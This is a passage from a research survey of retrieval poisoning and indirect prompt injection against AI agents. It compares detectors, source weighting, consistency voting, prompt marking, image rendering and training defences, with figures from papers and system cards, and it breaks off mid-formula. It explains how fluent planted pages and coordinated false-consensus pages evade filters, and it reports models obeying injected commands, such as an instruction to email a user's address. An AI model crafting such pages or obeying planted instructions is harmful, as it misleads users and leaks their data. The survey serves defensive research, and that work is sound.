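All four types of planted page appeared in both training and testing, and none of them changed in response to the filter. An attacker who knew the features could write a page with fewer spam cues, then test and revise it until it passed the filter.

Reducing a model's exposure to planted instructions is also different from reducing successful attacks. Zhou and colleagues gave 104 attacked cases to two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. The filter removed the planted instruction from 83 cases. But the researchers couldn't confirm any case where either model had obeyed the instruction without the filter, so they couldn't show that the filter reduced successful attacks.

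The valve seller's guide has no instructions to the agent, so *i* and *ir* would be close to zero. The filter could catch it only through the spam score, which wrongly removes the most honest pages when used alone.

### Detectors that learned the wrong cue

Published results for other filters may be too good, because a filter can score well by spotting a giveaway in the test passages. PoisonedRAG, an attack widely used to test defences, starts every planted passage with the target question, word for word. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) examined 21 published evaluations of defences. Eight verifiably used passages built this way, and five others used passages with a different giveaway, such as unusual length or repetition.

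The researchers deleted only the question from PoisonedRAG's passages, and the retriever still returned 93% of them for their target questions. The researchers then rebuilt RAGuard, a filter from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) that combines perplexity with text similarity. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and the share of planted passages it missed rose from 19% to 76%.

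A filter can also rate planted passages as riskier than honest ones and still miss them, because their scores fall below its threshold. Kumar and Sahaym used shuffled words to pad planted medical passages to the length of honest ones. Their own trained detector still gave most planted passages a higher risk than honest ones, with an AUROC of 0.953. But the scores had dropped below the threshold, so it missed 98.6% of the planted passages. Moving the threshold to allow 5% false alarms would have reduced the misses to 32%. A developer who looked only at AUROC would have missed this failure. Twelve of the 21 evaluations don't report a false-alarm rate at the threshold the filter uses, so readers can't tell whether those filters have the same problem.

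Results also depend on how a tester counts successes. Dahal and Xiong searched answers for the attacker's text and found that TrustRAG, a published defence, prevented 20 bad answers out of 100 and introduced 20 new ones. When they read those 40 cases, they confirmed 16 of the prevented ones but only 6 of the new ones. In the other 14 new cases, the model mentioned the false claim to question or reject it. By contrast, they found that adding a plain warning to the prompt raised the share of answers that a language model judged to endorse the false claim from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA with one planted passage.

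### Fluent pages that people rarely flag

Older attacks often produced odd text that filters and human readers can spot. Some repeated the query, and others added strings of word fragments that moved the embedding towards it. Huang and colleagues penalized their models for repeating the query and rewarded them for changing the facts relevant to it. The resulting pages read like ordinary prose. Their average perplexity was between 12 and 32 on the tests, compared with thousands for an older method that swaps individual words.

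These pages also misled the models that read them. On 100 questions with ordinary Wikipedia results, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B both had an accuracy of 0.70. With planted pages in the results, accuracy stayed near 0.30 however many passages the models received. Huang and colleagues found it hardest to outrank genuine pages that answered the question directly and briefly, because a planted page could hardly match the question better. The boiler's owner may therefore be somewhat safer if the maker's manual states the pressure in one plain sentence.

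In *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026), ten annotators with experience in language research rated 600 documents, 150 from each of four types. They flagged as suspicious 83% of the documents from an early attack, 57% of those from PoisonedRAG, 14.7% of fluent planted documents and 7.3% of honest ones. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.064), but the study is too small to show that people can't tell these two types apart at all. A perplexity filter did no better, catching 8.7% of the fluent planted documents.

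A stronger relevance model helps somewhat. Qian's planted documents reached the top ten for 85% of questions without a reranker and for 68% with MonoT5 as the reranker. MonoT5's score for the top document was one of the better QPP predictors on honest collections, but the 68% figure is a reason not to treat a high score as a sign of safety.

Newer retrievers resist the garbled attacks. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) planted 50 passages in collections of millions and checked whether any reached the top 20 for questions the attacker hadn't seen. At least one did for 89% to 99.5% of questions with Contriever, which predates the shift to retrievers based on large language models. The figure was 11% or less with Qwen3-Embedding and zero with GTE. Passages made for one retriever worked on another less than 1% of the time.

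The evidence doesn't show that better retrievers solve the problem. Li and colleagues tested unreadable text that had to match many unknown questions at once. Huang and colleagues wrote one readable page for each known question, and the pages from their best model ranked first in 84% of searches on RepLLaMA, a retriever built on a large language model. Nobody seems to have run the readable attack on GTE or Qwen3-Embedding, but a page that really is about the question should rank well on any good retriever, so there is little reason to expect these two to offer much protection.

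### Evidence beyond a single list

If a page's text and score can both look normal, its behaviour over many searches may still give it away. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested a detector that compares how often a document appears for sensitive queries, such as how to bypass a login, and for ordinary ones:

$$\mathrm{QPD}(d)=\frac{\mathrm{freq}_{\text{sensitive}}(d)}{\mathrm{freq}_{\text{sensitive}}(d)+\mathrm{freq}_{\text{ordinary}}(d)}$$

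A document that appears in 40% of sensitive searches and 10% of ordinary ones scores 0.8. A score near 1 suggests that somebody wrote the document for the sensitive queries alone. (QPD stands for query pattern differential and has nothing to do with QPP.)

The table compares it with detectors that look only at the documents or at which ones appear together. F1 combines both the share of flagged documents that were planted and the share of planted documents that the detector flagged.

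| Detector | F1, Wikipedia articles | F1, security questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour across queries (QPD) | 0.632 | 0.171 |
| Unusual words | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Distance from the collection's average embedding | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Documents that appear together | 0.182 | 0.003 |

QPD does best on both collections, but it does poorly on the security site, where legitimate pages also discuss how to bypass a login. At a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, it caught only 17% of planted documents there, compared with 67% among the Wikipedia articles. Thornton calls these results exploratory, and the comparison between collections is based on nine attacks in each.

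An attacker can also lower the score by making a page appear in ordinary searches. Thornton counted an attack as successful only if the planted pages stayed out of most ordinary searches, an assumption that favours QPD. It also affects his main result, that combining BM25 with a dense retriever cut the retrieval of planted pages from 38% to 0% in 50 attacks. The combined retriever returned the planted pages in all 25 trials when the attacker targeted both of its parts. The reported success rate was 20% to 44% only because many of those pages also appeared in ordinary searches, which would not matter to a seller who wants to be found.

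QPD needs a log of searches over a fixed collection, so it suits a company's own files. An agent on the open web sees a page once and has no such log.

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) proposes hiding one stretch of a document at a time and recomputing the document's similarity to the query. If hiding a few words makes the similarity drop sharply, those words may be there only to get the page retrieved. This test would probably miss a deceptive page that is fluent and stays on topic throughout, and it might flag an honest page that has only one relevant sentence.

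Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) observe in *Through the Stealth Lens* that a few planted passages can control an answer only if they influence the model more than the honest ones do. Their method measures this influence through the model's attention and removes passages that receive an abnormal amount. Accuracy was up to about 20% higher than with earlier defences, but attacks designed to hide the pattern still succeeded up to 35% of the time. The method needs access to the model's internals. It could also remove the one honest page that has the answer, because a good model should give more attention to that page too.

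### Warnings and endorsements

Attackers want their pages to rank well, so they have a reason to raise relevance estimates but rarely to lower them. A low estimate therefore remains mostly informative under attack, while a high one becomes much less informative. An agent can reasonably search again because MaxScore is low, but it shouldn't believe a page, skip a check or take a riskier action because MaxScore is high.

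| Signal | How an attacker can make it look good | What it can still warn about |
|---|---|---|
| MaxScore and WIG | Match the query more closely than honest pages do | Nothing in the results matches the query well |
| NQC | Plant a few high-scoring pages, but not enough to fill the list | An extreme spread, if the developer knows the normal range |
| A-Pair-Ratio and volume | Plant several similar pages | Near-copies at the top of the list |
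| Relevance labels from a language model | Answer the question, wrongly | No page is about the question |
| Overlap with the query, and spam cues | Paraphrase, and use fewer of the query's words | Crude keyword stuffing |
| Perplexity | Write fluently | Garbled text |
| Behaviour across queries | Appear in ordinary searches too | Pages that surface only for sensitive questions |

The entries for the QPP methods are inferences, except for the MaxScore arithmetic. A developer can easily check them by adding a few test pages to a private copy of the collection and recomputing the estimates.

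An attacker can set off a warning on purpose, so the agent's response to warnings also needs some thought. After a warning, the detectors that Dahal and Xiong tested give no answer at all, so one crude page that matches the query too well could stop the agent from answering on any topic the attacker chose. SearchInject withholds only the suspicious page and takes the next one from the list, which keeps the honest pages available.

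## Weighing documents by their source and their agreement

An agent can weigh a document by who published it as well as by its relevance, and it can prefer claims that several sources make.

### Weights for types of source

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the query by a weight λ for the type of source that published it:

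$$\mathrm{score}(q,d)=\mathrm{sim}(q,d)\times\lambda(s_d)$$

They set the weights by judgment: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organizations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. These weights might give the boiler pages the following scores.

| Page | Retrieval score | Type and weight | New score |
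|---|---|---|---|
| Valve seller's guide | 0.90 | Organization, 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Homeowner's blog | 0.85 | Blog, 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Maker's support page | 0.80 | Organization, 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Maker's manual | 0.75 | Organization, 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Encyclopedia article | 0.45 | Unknown, 0.35 | 0.16 |

The blog falls from second place to fourth, but the seller's guide stays first because the seller and the maker are both organizations. The guide would score 0.45 and drop to third if the system had labelled it a blog.

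The researchers tested the method on 120 health documents and ten queries, reranking the 15 most similar documents and keeping five. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. But they had marked relevance by topic, not source, so the weights could help only because the relevant documents in this small collection tended to come from highly weighted types, which might not be true of another collection.

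Ten of the documents made false medical claims. They took up 16 of the 50 places in the results before reweighting and 14 after. Their share fell for four queries, stayed the same for four and rose for two. The share can rise when a false user post overtakes an honest page with an even lower weight. The test favoured the method because every false document carried one of the low-weight labels. When the researchers gave false documents better labels, reweighting was less effective at keeping them out.

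*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that naming a source changes how much weight a model gives a message, even when nothing in the input verifies the name. The system should therefore take the source label from the web address or another record outside the text.

### Estimating reliability from past answers

A type says little about an individual source. RA-RAG, a method from Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimates how accurate each source is by comparing it with the others. A language model answers a set of check questions from one source at a time, saying "I don't know" if the source has nothing relevant. For each question, the sources then vote on the answer, at first with equal weights. A source's estimated reliability *ŵ* is the share of its answers that match the winners, leaving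 out "I don't know". With *N* sources, its new weight is

$$v=N\hat{w}-1$$

The vote and the estimates repeat until the weights settle.

Suppose a boiler maker's site, a blog and a forum answer the same ten questions. The maker's site agrees with the blog but not the forum on five, and with the forum but not the blog on four. On the tenth, the blog and the forum give 2.5 bar and the maker's site gives 1.2 bar.

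| Source | Matches, round 1 | New weight | Matches, round 2 | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | 9 of 10 | 1.7 | 10 of 10 | 2.0 |
| Blog | 6 of 10 | 0.8 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 |
| Forum | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 4 of 10 | 0.2 |

In round 1, 2.5 bar wins the tenth question by two votes to one. In round 2, 1.2 bar wins because the maker's weight of 1.7 exceeds the other two sources' combined 1.3. A source that matched fewer than a third of the winning answers would get a negative weight and count against whatever it claimed.

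Hwang and colleagues give a similar case with six simulated sources. When asked when season 8 of *Shameless* returns, two sources gave November 2018, one gave the correct date, November 2017, and three gave no date. The two incorrect sources had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, and the correct one had 0.89. The formula gives the correct source a weight of 4.34 and the two incorrect sources a combined weight of 1.48.

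The method can just as easily give more weight to unreliable sources, because no step compares an answer with the truth. If the blog and the forum copied each other, they would win all ten votes and each get a weight of 2.0. A maker that agreed with them on four questions would get a weight of 0.2, and further rounds would change nothing.

In a simulation with nine sources, up to seven of them wrong 90% of the time, RA-RAG performed far better than a simple majority vote, which got much worse with more than four bad sources. But if the seven had agreed on one false answer to each question, RA-RAG's first vote would have made them look reliable. The simulation is therefore little evidence of how RA-RAG would perform against a coordinated campaign.

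For real sources, the estimates were fairly close to the results of fact-checks. Hwang and colleagues checked claims by two politicians and an account on X against Google News, and estimated reliabilities of 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66. Fact-checks gave 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74. The method has difficulty with specialized topics, which have few other sources to compare, and its estimates would be out of date if somebody hacked a reliable account. It also needs several answers from each source, but an agent on the open web may see a site only once.

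### Keeping the largest consistent set

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, look for agreement within a single search, so their method needs no history.

1. The model answers the question from each document alone. Documents that produce "I don't know" drop out.
2. A smaller model, trained to recognize contradictions, compares every pair of answers.
3. Software finds the largest set of documents in which no two answers contradict each other.
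4. If several sets are equally large, the software chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents.
5. The model answers the question again, using only the documents in that set.

In the paper's example, an attacker has corrupted two of five documents. The largest consistent sets are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}, because documents 3 and 5 contradict each other and document 4 isn't in any consistent set of three. The method keeps {1, 2, 3} because document 3 ranks above document 5, and it would do so even if document 3 were corrupted. The tie also means the contradiction test has made a mistake, because with a perfect test the three honest documents would be the only consistent set of three.

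The boiler search produces a worse result. The answers are 2.5, 2.5, 1.2, 1.2 and "I don't know", so {1, 2} and {3, 4} tie. The tie-break keeps the seller's guide and the blog, and the model receives only pages with the wrong pressure.

#### What the theorem assumes

If the contradiction test is perfect and fewer than half of the documents are malicious, the method keeps exactly the honest ones. The main theorem allows an imperfect test but assumes the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents. Under these conditions, the chance of keeping a malicious document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

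One condition is that the test misses few contradictions between honest and malicious documents. The maximum miss rate varies but is always below 37%. Another condition is that the test rarely finds a contradiction between two honest documents. The maximum rate of these false alarms falls as documents are added, from below one pair in 16 with eight honest documents to below one in 160 with 80. A test with a fixed error rate will eventually fail this condition, so the guarantee doesn't mean that adding documents always makes the method safer.

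The proof also assumes that the test's mistakes are independent. An attacker who found a wording that the test missed could probably use it against every honest document at once. Shen and colleagues tried one such wording, which made the model answer "A or B", where A is right and B is the attacker's answer. In a version of the method for 50 documents, the top-ranked malicious document then survived for 72% of questions, up from 61%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model often chose A when it wrote the final answer.

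The researchers simulated small sets of documents, using a test that wrongly flagged 5% of honest pairs and missed 20% or 40% of real contradictions. The method still worked with up to about three malicious documents out of 10, or seven out of 20.

#### Accuracy and running time

The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, one of them malicious. The malicious document contained either an instruction to the model or a false claim. RobustRAG, an earlier defence, also has the model answer from each document separately, but builds the final answer from keywords that enough of those answers share. Scores are the percentage of correct answers for Natural Questions and a judge's rating out of 100 for biographies.

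| Task and method | No attack | Instruction, rank 1 | Instruction, rank 10 | False claim, rank 1 | False claim, rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: no defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| Questions: RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 58.0 | 58.8 |
| Questions: ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 65.8 |
| Biographies: no defence | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 | 75.2 | 72.9 |
| Biographies: RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 | 60.9 | 64.8 |
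| Biographies: ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 | 79.3 | 79.9 |

ReliabilityRAG performs almost as well as an undefended system when there is no attack, and it works for long answers, where reducing each document to keywords loses too much detail. Its largest gains are against injected instructions. A single false claim did less damage to the undefended system on these two tasks, so the defence had less to recover.

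With Mistral-7B, the method raised the median time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds, mostly because the model had to answer from each document separately. Finding the largest consistent set of answers took less than a millisecond, but that time grows exponentially with the number of documents. For 50 documents, Shen and colleagues therefore draw 20 random pairs, favouring highly ranked documents, and look for the largest consistent set among the answers from those pairs. This version took 1.32 seconds, compared with 0.25 without a defence.

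### When an attacker captures the ranks or the majority

The tie-break is based on the assumption that high ranks are hard to capture, because search engines have fought spam for more than two decades. That may be reasonable for a major web search engine, but it is less so for a company's own retriever, given that the false pages in the VerTox experiments ranked first in most searches. Relying on rank also makes the top place more valuable to an attacker. In the 50-document version, a malicious document survived for 61% of questions when it ranked first, 12% when it ranked 25th and under 1% when it ranked last.

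The one-fifth limit is also easy to exceed. SearchGEO's false-consensus attack used up to three pages in ten results. And documents that lack the answer drop out before the vote, so planted pages may make up a larger share of the votes than of the results. Only 19% to 31% of the documents in Shen and colleagues' original question sets contained the correct answer word for word. If three genuine documents in ten contain the answer, one planted page makes up a quarter of the votes.

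Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, planted three passages that supported the same false answer in different words. They used a simplified version of ReliabilityRAG that treats any two answers that don't match as a contradiction. The rates without a defense come from a separate run with the same questions and honest passages.

| Planted passages in the top five | ASR, no defence | ASR, simplified ReliabilityRAG |
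|---|---|---|
| One | 48% | 23% |
| Two | 54% | 52% |
| Three | 58% | 59% |

The defence halves the attack success rate against one malicious passage but barely lowers it against two or three. This is consistent with the theorem, because two malicious passages out of five already exceed its limit. The simplified version also lowered accuracy from 33% to 22% when there was no attack, a loss that Shen and colleagues didn't see. It may be too strict in treating every mismatch as a contradiction.

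The researchers' own defence, CoordGuard, treats close agreement as a warning. It links passages that are similar to each other and to the query, then removes the most tightly linked group.

Removing a group whenever one formed cut the attack success rate from 58% to 17%, but accuracy when there was no attack fell from 33% to 19%. In 80% of the questions where this accuracy fell, the answer depended on a single source whose passages formed the group. In the boiler search, CoordGuard might well remove the maker's two pages. A milder setting, which acts only on unusually high scores, kept accuracy at 32% but let 33% of attacks succeed.

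### Copies and common origin

Several sources can also agree because they copied the same report. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. Most copies came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication.

They then gave four models false claims about invented people, with reports from invented outlets. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims as true. The third column shows the results when the reports came with a note that they were all reprints of one agency story.

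| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies and the note | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two smaller models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to it too strongly. Three reprints provide only as much evidence as one report, and the model accepted claims backed by one report 64% of the time. But when the note accompanied the reprints, it rejected every claim, including the true ones. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim instead of using it to count sources.

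Removing copies before the model sees them works better. In a simulated news stream, showing models only one report from each group of copies reduced the share of copied lies they accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims they accepted by at most 4.2 points. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) compares this kind of remedy with others, such as discounting reports by how much they overlap.

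A simple rule that requires two independent sources is much weaker. The researchers' detector, which compares sequences of words, catches 92% of lightly edited copies. If an attacker publishes ten such copies, the chance that the detector misses at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, and each missed copy looks like a second source. The detector caught none of the copies that language models had reworded.

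For reworded copies, the researchers tested a measure of new information:

$$\mathrm{Novelty}=\frac{\text{names, figures and quotations missing from the earlier report}}{\text{all names, figures and quotations in the later report}}$$

If a later report has ten such items and only two are new, its novelty is 0.2. A report with novelty below 0.4 counts as a copy. This test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. When phi4 added invented details, the test caught 74% of the rewrites. It caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had written from a shared source, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own.

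Neither detector can expose separate publishers who agree on a lie without copying each other. Asking several models to read the same pages doesn't help either. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that when every retrieved document was poisoned, models from three companies had an agreement score of 0.96 and were wrong 99% of the time.

### Sources that models already prefer

Models rank sources even when nobody asks them to. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting records from invented sources. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts.

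Repetition reversed this order. Every model preferred a social media account's record to the government's when the record appeared twice under that account, but the models still preferred the government's when two accounts shared a single copy. Repeating the text therefore affected the models' preferences more than adding supporters did.

Metales and colleagues got a different result with Llama 3.2, which both teams tested. The model accepted none of the false claims when three copies came from one outlet, and 71% when they came from three different outlets. The model had to choose between two records in one study and judge whether a claim was true in the other, so a developer would need to test how repetition affects the agent on its actual task.

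Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues also trained a small model to give the same answer with and without the repeated record. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources.

Models also have preferences among real publishers. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on 3,855 news events. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose, and telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference. Most of the 12 models were small, but the larger ones had stronger preferences.

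Some of these preferences are sensible. When choosing between research papers, models picked one labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health topics but 19% for computer vision. Other preferences depend on how the name is written. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the full name and in 53% when given the account name @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit such preferences by imitating a trusted name.

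A developer who adds source weights to a retriever may therefore count a publisher's reputation twice, once in the ranking and again when the model reads the name. Hiding publishers' names from the model after reranking would avoid this, but the agent would then need another way to cite its sources.

### The case for and against a fixed ranking

A fixed ranking takes little compute, anyone can inspect it, and a source can't raise its weight by publishing more pages. It can also put a correct source first when other sources disagree with it. The boiler's maker published both correct pages, so a count of independent sources finds one for 1.2 bar and two for 2.5 bar. If a manufacturer's site had a weight of 0.95 for questions about its own products, the support page would score 0.76 and the manual 0.71, ahead of the seller's guide at 0.63.

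The same weight would be a mistake if the user asked whether Marlow boilers tend to leak. The maker has a reason to play down the problem, and owners on a forum may know more. Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but point out that outside interests can capture an institution, and that people whom institutions overlook can be more credible about their own situation.

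Multiplying similarity by a source weight can also exclude a source almost completely. Similarity can't exceed 1, so under Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's weights an unknown source can't score above 0.35. A peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of only 0.37 beats it, even if the unknown source answers the question exactly. The researchers also tried adjusting the weights after each query. Over ten queries, the weights for blogs, users' posts, AI-generated text and unknown sources never changed, because none of these reached the top five. A new source that starts with a low weight may therefore never rank high enough for its weight to increase.

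Relying on agreement can also lead an agent to reject true claims. The first page to call Charles king in September 2022 contradicted years of accurate pages that called him heir, so an agent that kept only the largest consistent set of documents would have discarded it. In Metales and colleagues' simulation, half of the true claims had only one independent source, so a rule requiring two rejected them.

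A less drastic approach uses source weights only to break ties between documents that match the query about equally well, and sets the weights separately for each kind of question. The agent could also reserve one place in its input for the most relevant page from an unfamiliar source. If that page contradicts the others, the agent can search for its specific claim or tell the user which sources disagree and why. An attacker could also fill that place, so the agent should treat the page as a reason to check further, never as enough evidence for a risky action. To test whether the weights are too harsh, a developer can collect questions that only a little-known source answers correctly and count how often the agent uses that source.

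## Keeping retrieved text from giving instructions

Source weights and agreement between pages can help an agent decide which pressure to believe, but not whose orders to follow. Even if every claim on the boiler maker's support page is true, that is no reason to follow an instruction there for AI assistants to email the user's address to the maker. The page's track record is evidence that its claims are true, but a command isn't true or false, so the agent should carry it out only if somebody entitled to direct the agent wants it done. The user asked for a pressure reading and for the manual's steps in one app, and neither request covers the email.

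*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an instruction whose authority depends on what the user asked for. A document contains a request to send the completed report to an address. If the user wants a summary, that request is just part of the content. If the user has asked the agent to do whatever the document says, the agent should send the report. A filter that checks only the document therefore can't determine whether the agent should follow the request.

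### What the developers' policies require

OpenAI and Anthropic both give retrieved text no authority by default. OpenAI has had this rule since its first Model Spec, which required models to treat instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs "as information rather than instructions to follow" (quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*).

Both companies have this rule, but OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* resolves conflicts between instructions by authority level, while Anthropic relies more on judgment. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool's output to be accurate unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but that trust does not extend to instructions in the output. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should take their presence into account when deciding how to carry out the user's wishes.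 It should treat instructions in reports from other copies of Claude working under it the same way.

A written policy doesn't stop an attack, so developers also need ways to enforce it.

### Marking retrieved text in the prompt

The simplest method is to show the model which text came from outside. Spotlighting does this by putting special markers around the text, and sandwiching does it by repeating the task afterward. Another method encloses the text in a random sequence of characters. An attacker can't guess the sequence, so they can't copy it to make the text appear to end early.

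*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) compares such methods on Llama-3-8B, using four sets of injected instructions. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

| Method | SEP (mixed tasks) | PI-Attack (classification) | DataSentinel (classification) | Math-Tutor (maths problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 21.3% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Reminder to ignore embedded commands | 30.9% | 16.1% | 20.7% | 19.9% |
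| Sandwiching | 25.5% | 4.6% | 13.8% | 13.2% |
| Fixed delimiters | 11.7% | 9.0% | 22.4% | 4.1% |
| Random sequence | 15.8% | 2.1% | 12.1% | 26.6% |

Enclosing text in random sequences worked best on PI-Attack, but on Math-Tutor it did worse than no defence. No method was reliable across all four sets, probably because the model still has to decide what to do with the text between the markers.

*PARSE* (Pai, 2026) tested marking on 122 real documents, such as company filings and medical abstracts, with commands written in the same professional language as the text around them. Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 25.4% to 18.9%, and the agent completed 92.6% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 91.8% without a defence. Sandwiching also lowered the attack success rate to 18.9%, with 91.0% of tasks completed. Neither reduction in attack success was statistically significant after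 correcting for multiple comparisons. Markers around a whole filing don't show which of its sentences an attacker wrote.

Neither study tested attacks designed to defeat the markers. An attacker who knows the format can imitate fixed delimiters, or can write a command that looks like part of the user's task. Marking takes little effort, so it is still worth using, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to prevent a harmful action.

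### Showing documents as images

Some developers convert untrusted text to page images, which a model reads through its vision system. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 191 documents in both forms. The injected commands were to add a line to the model's answer, change its format, or replace it with a fixed phrase. These are the results for four of the models.

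| Model | Added line: text | Added line: image | Replaced answer: text | Replaced answer: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74% | 5% | 99% | 78% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% | 0% | 30% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94% | 47% | 31% | 0% |

Even with images, Qwen obeyed most commands to replace its answer, so a developer who tested only commands to add a line would wrongly conclude that images solve the problem. The protection also depended on how the page looked. Enlarging the font from 20 to 32 raised the success rate of replacement attacks on Qwen by more than 25 percentage points, presumably because the text was easier to read.

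On the original questions, models kept between 93% and 102% of their text scores. But when a question required evidence from two different parts of a document, Qwen kept only 62%. For added lines and format changes, an attacker who could try eight wordings largely closed the gap between text and images on Qwen and Gemini, but not on GPT-5-nano.

Even when the models hadn't followed a command in an image, they could often copy it out and identify it, so illegible text doesn't explain all the failed attacks. With the same page, models followed the command more often when the user had authorized it. They therefore take some account of who gave an instruction, at least when the user states the authorization directly.

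### Training models to rank instructions

Researchers at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. They trained a model on conflicting instructions from sources of different rank, and rewarded it for following the one from the higher-ranking source. StruQ put the user's instructions and the retrieved data in separate parts of a fixed format, then trained a model to follow only the first part. SecAlign trained a model on pairs of answers to a prompt containing an injected instruction, so that it would prefer the answer that did the user's task over the one that obeyed the injection.

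In tests by Zhang, Huang and Gu, SecAlign lowered the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B to 2.0% on SEP, 6.9% on DataSentinel and zero on the other two sets, far better than marking did. They also fine-tuned models on attacked examples without changing the models' design. This worked about as well on Llama, but with Mistral-7B, 17.8% of the attacks in PI-Attack still succeeded. Training can teach a model to recognize familiar attacks without teaching it a general rule about sources.

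More recent training uses attacks that improve along with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned through self-play to find successful attacks. OpenAI uses this model to make its other models more robust, and built it partly because its latest models already had near-perfect scores on the commonly used robustness tests. Such a score is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist a new attack.

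#### Figures from the developers' system cards

Developers publish injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The figures in the table come from accounts of those cards by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026), ctsd (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026) and Cross (*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026).

| Model | Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
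| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, attacker who adapts | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, attacker who adapts | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injection | 8.5% |
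| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.9% |

OpenAI's two models resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, so attacks through documents remain much harder for them to resist.

The rows don't rank the models. Opus 4.8 has a higher rate in coding than the older Opus 4.6, more likely because the test was harder than because the model is weaker. Models do seem to be improving on tests that stay the same. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that the September models improved further.

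The number of attempts matters as much as the model. If each attempt against GPT-6 Sol had an independent 2.9% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Attacks evidently succeed quickly on some tasks and never on others. An attacker who can send many emails or publish many pages needs only one of them to work, so a developer should look for the success rate after repeated attempts.

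### Carrying the source inside the network

A standard model has no internal record of where a token came from, so it has to infer that from the wording and the markers. In September 2026, Zhang, Huang and Gu added such a record to the network itself. The application gives every token one of four labels, which the researchers call rings: 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user and other permitted content, and 3 for untrusted outside text. The model adds a learned signal for the label to each token's representation. Every attention layer then adjusts its raw scores according to the labels:

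$$a_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}+B_{r_i,r_j}$$

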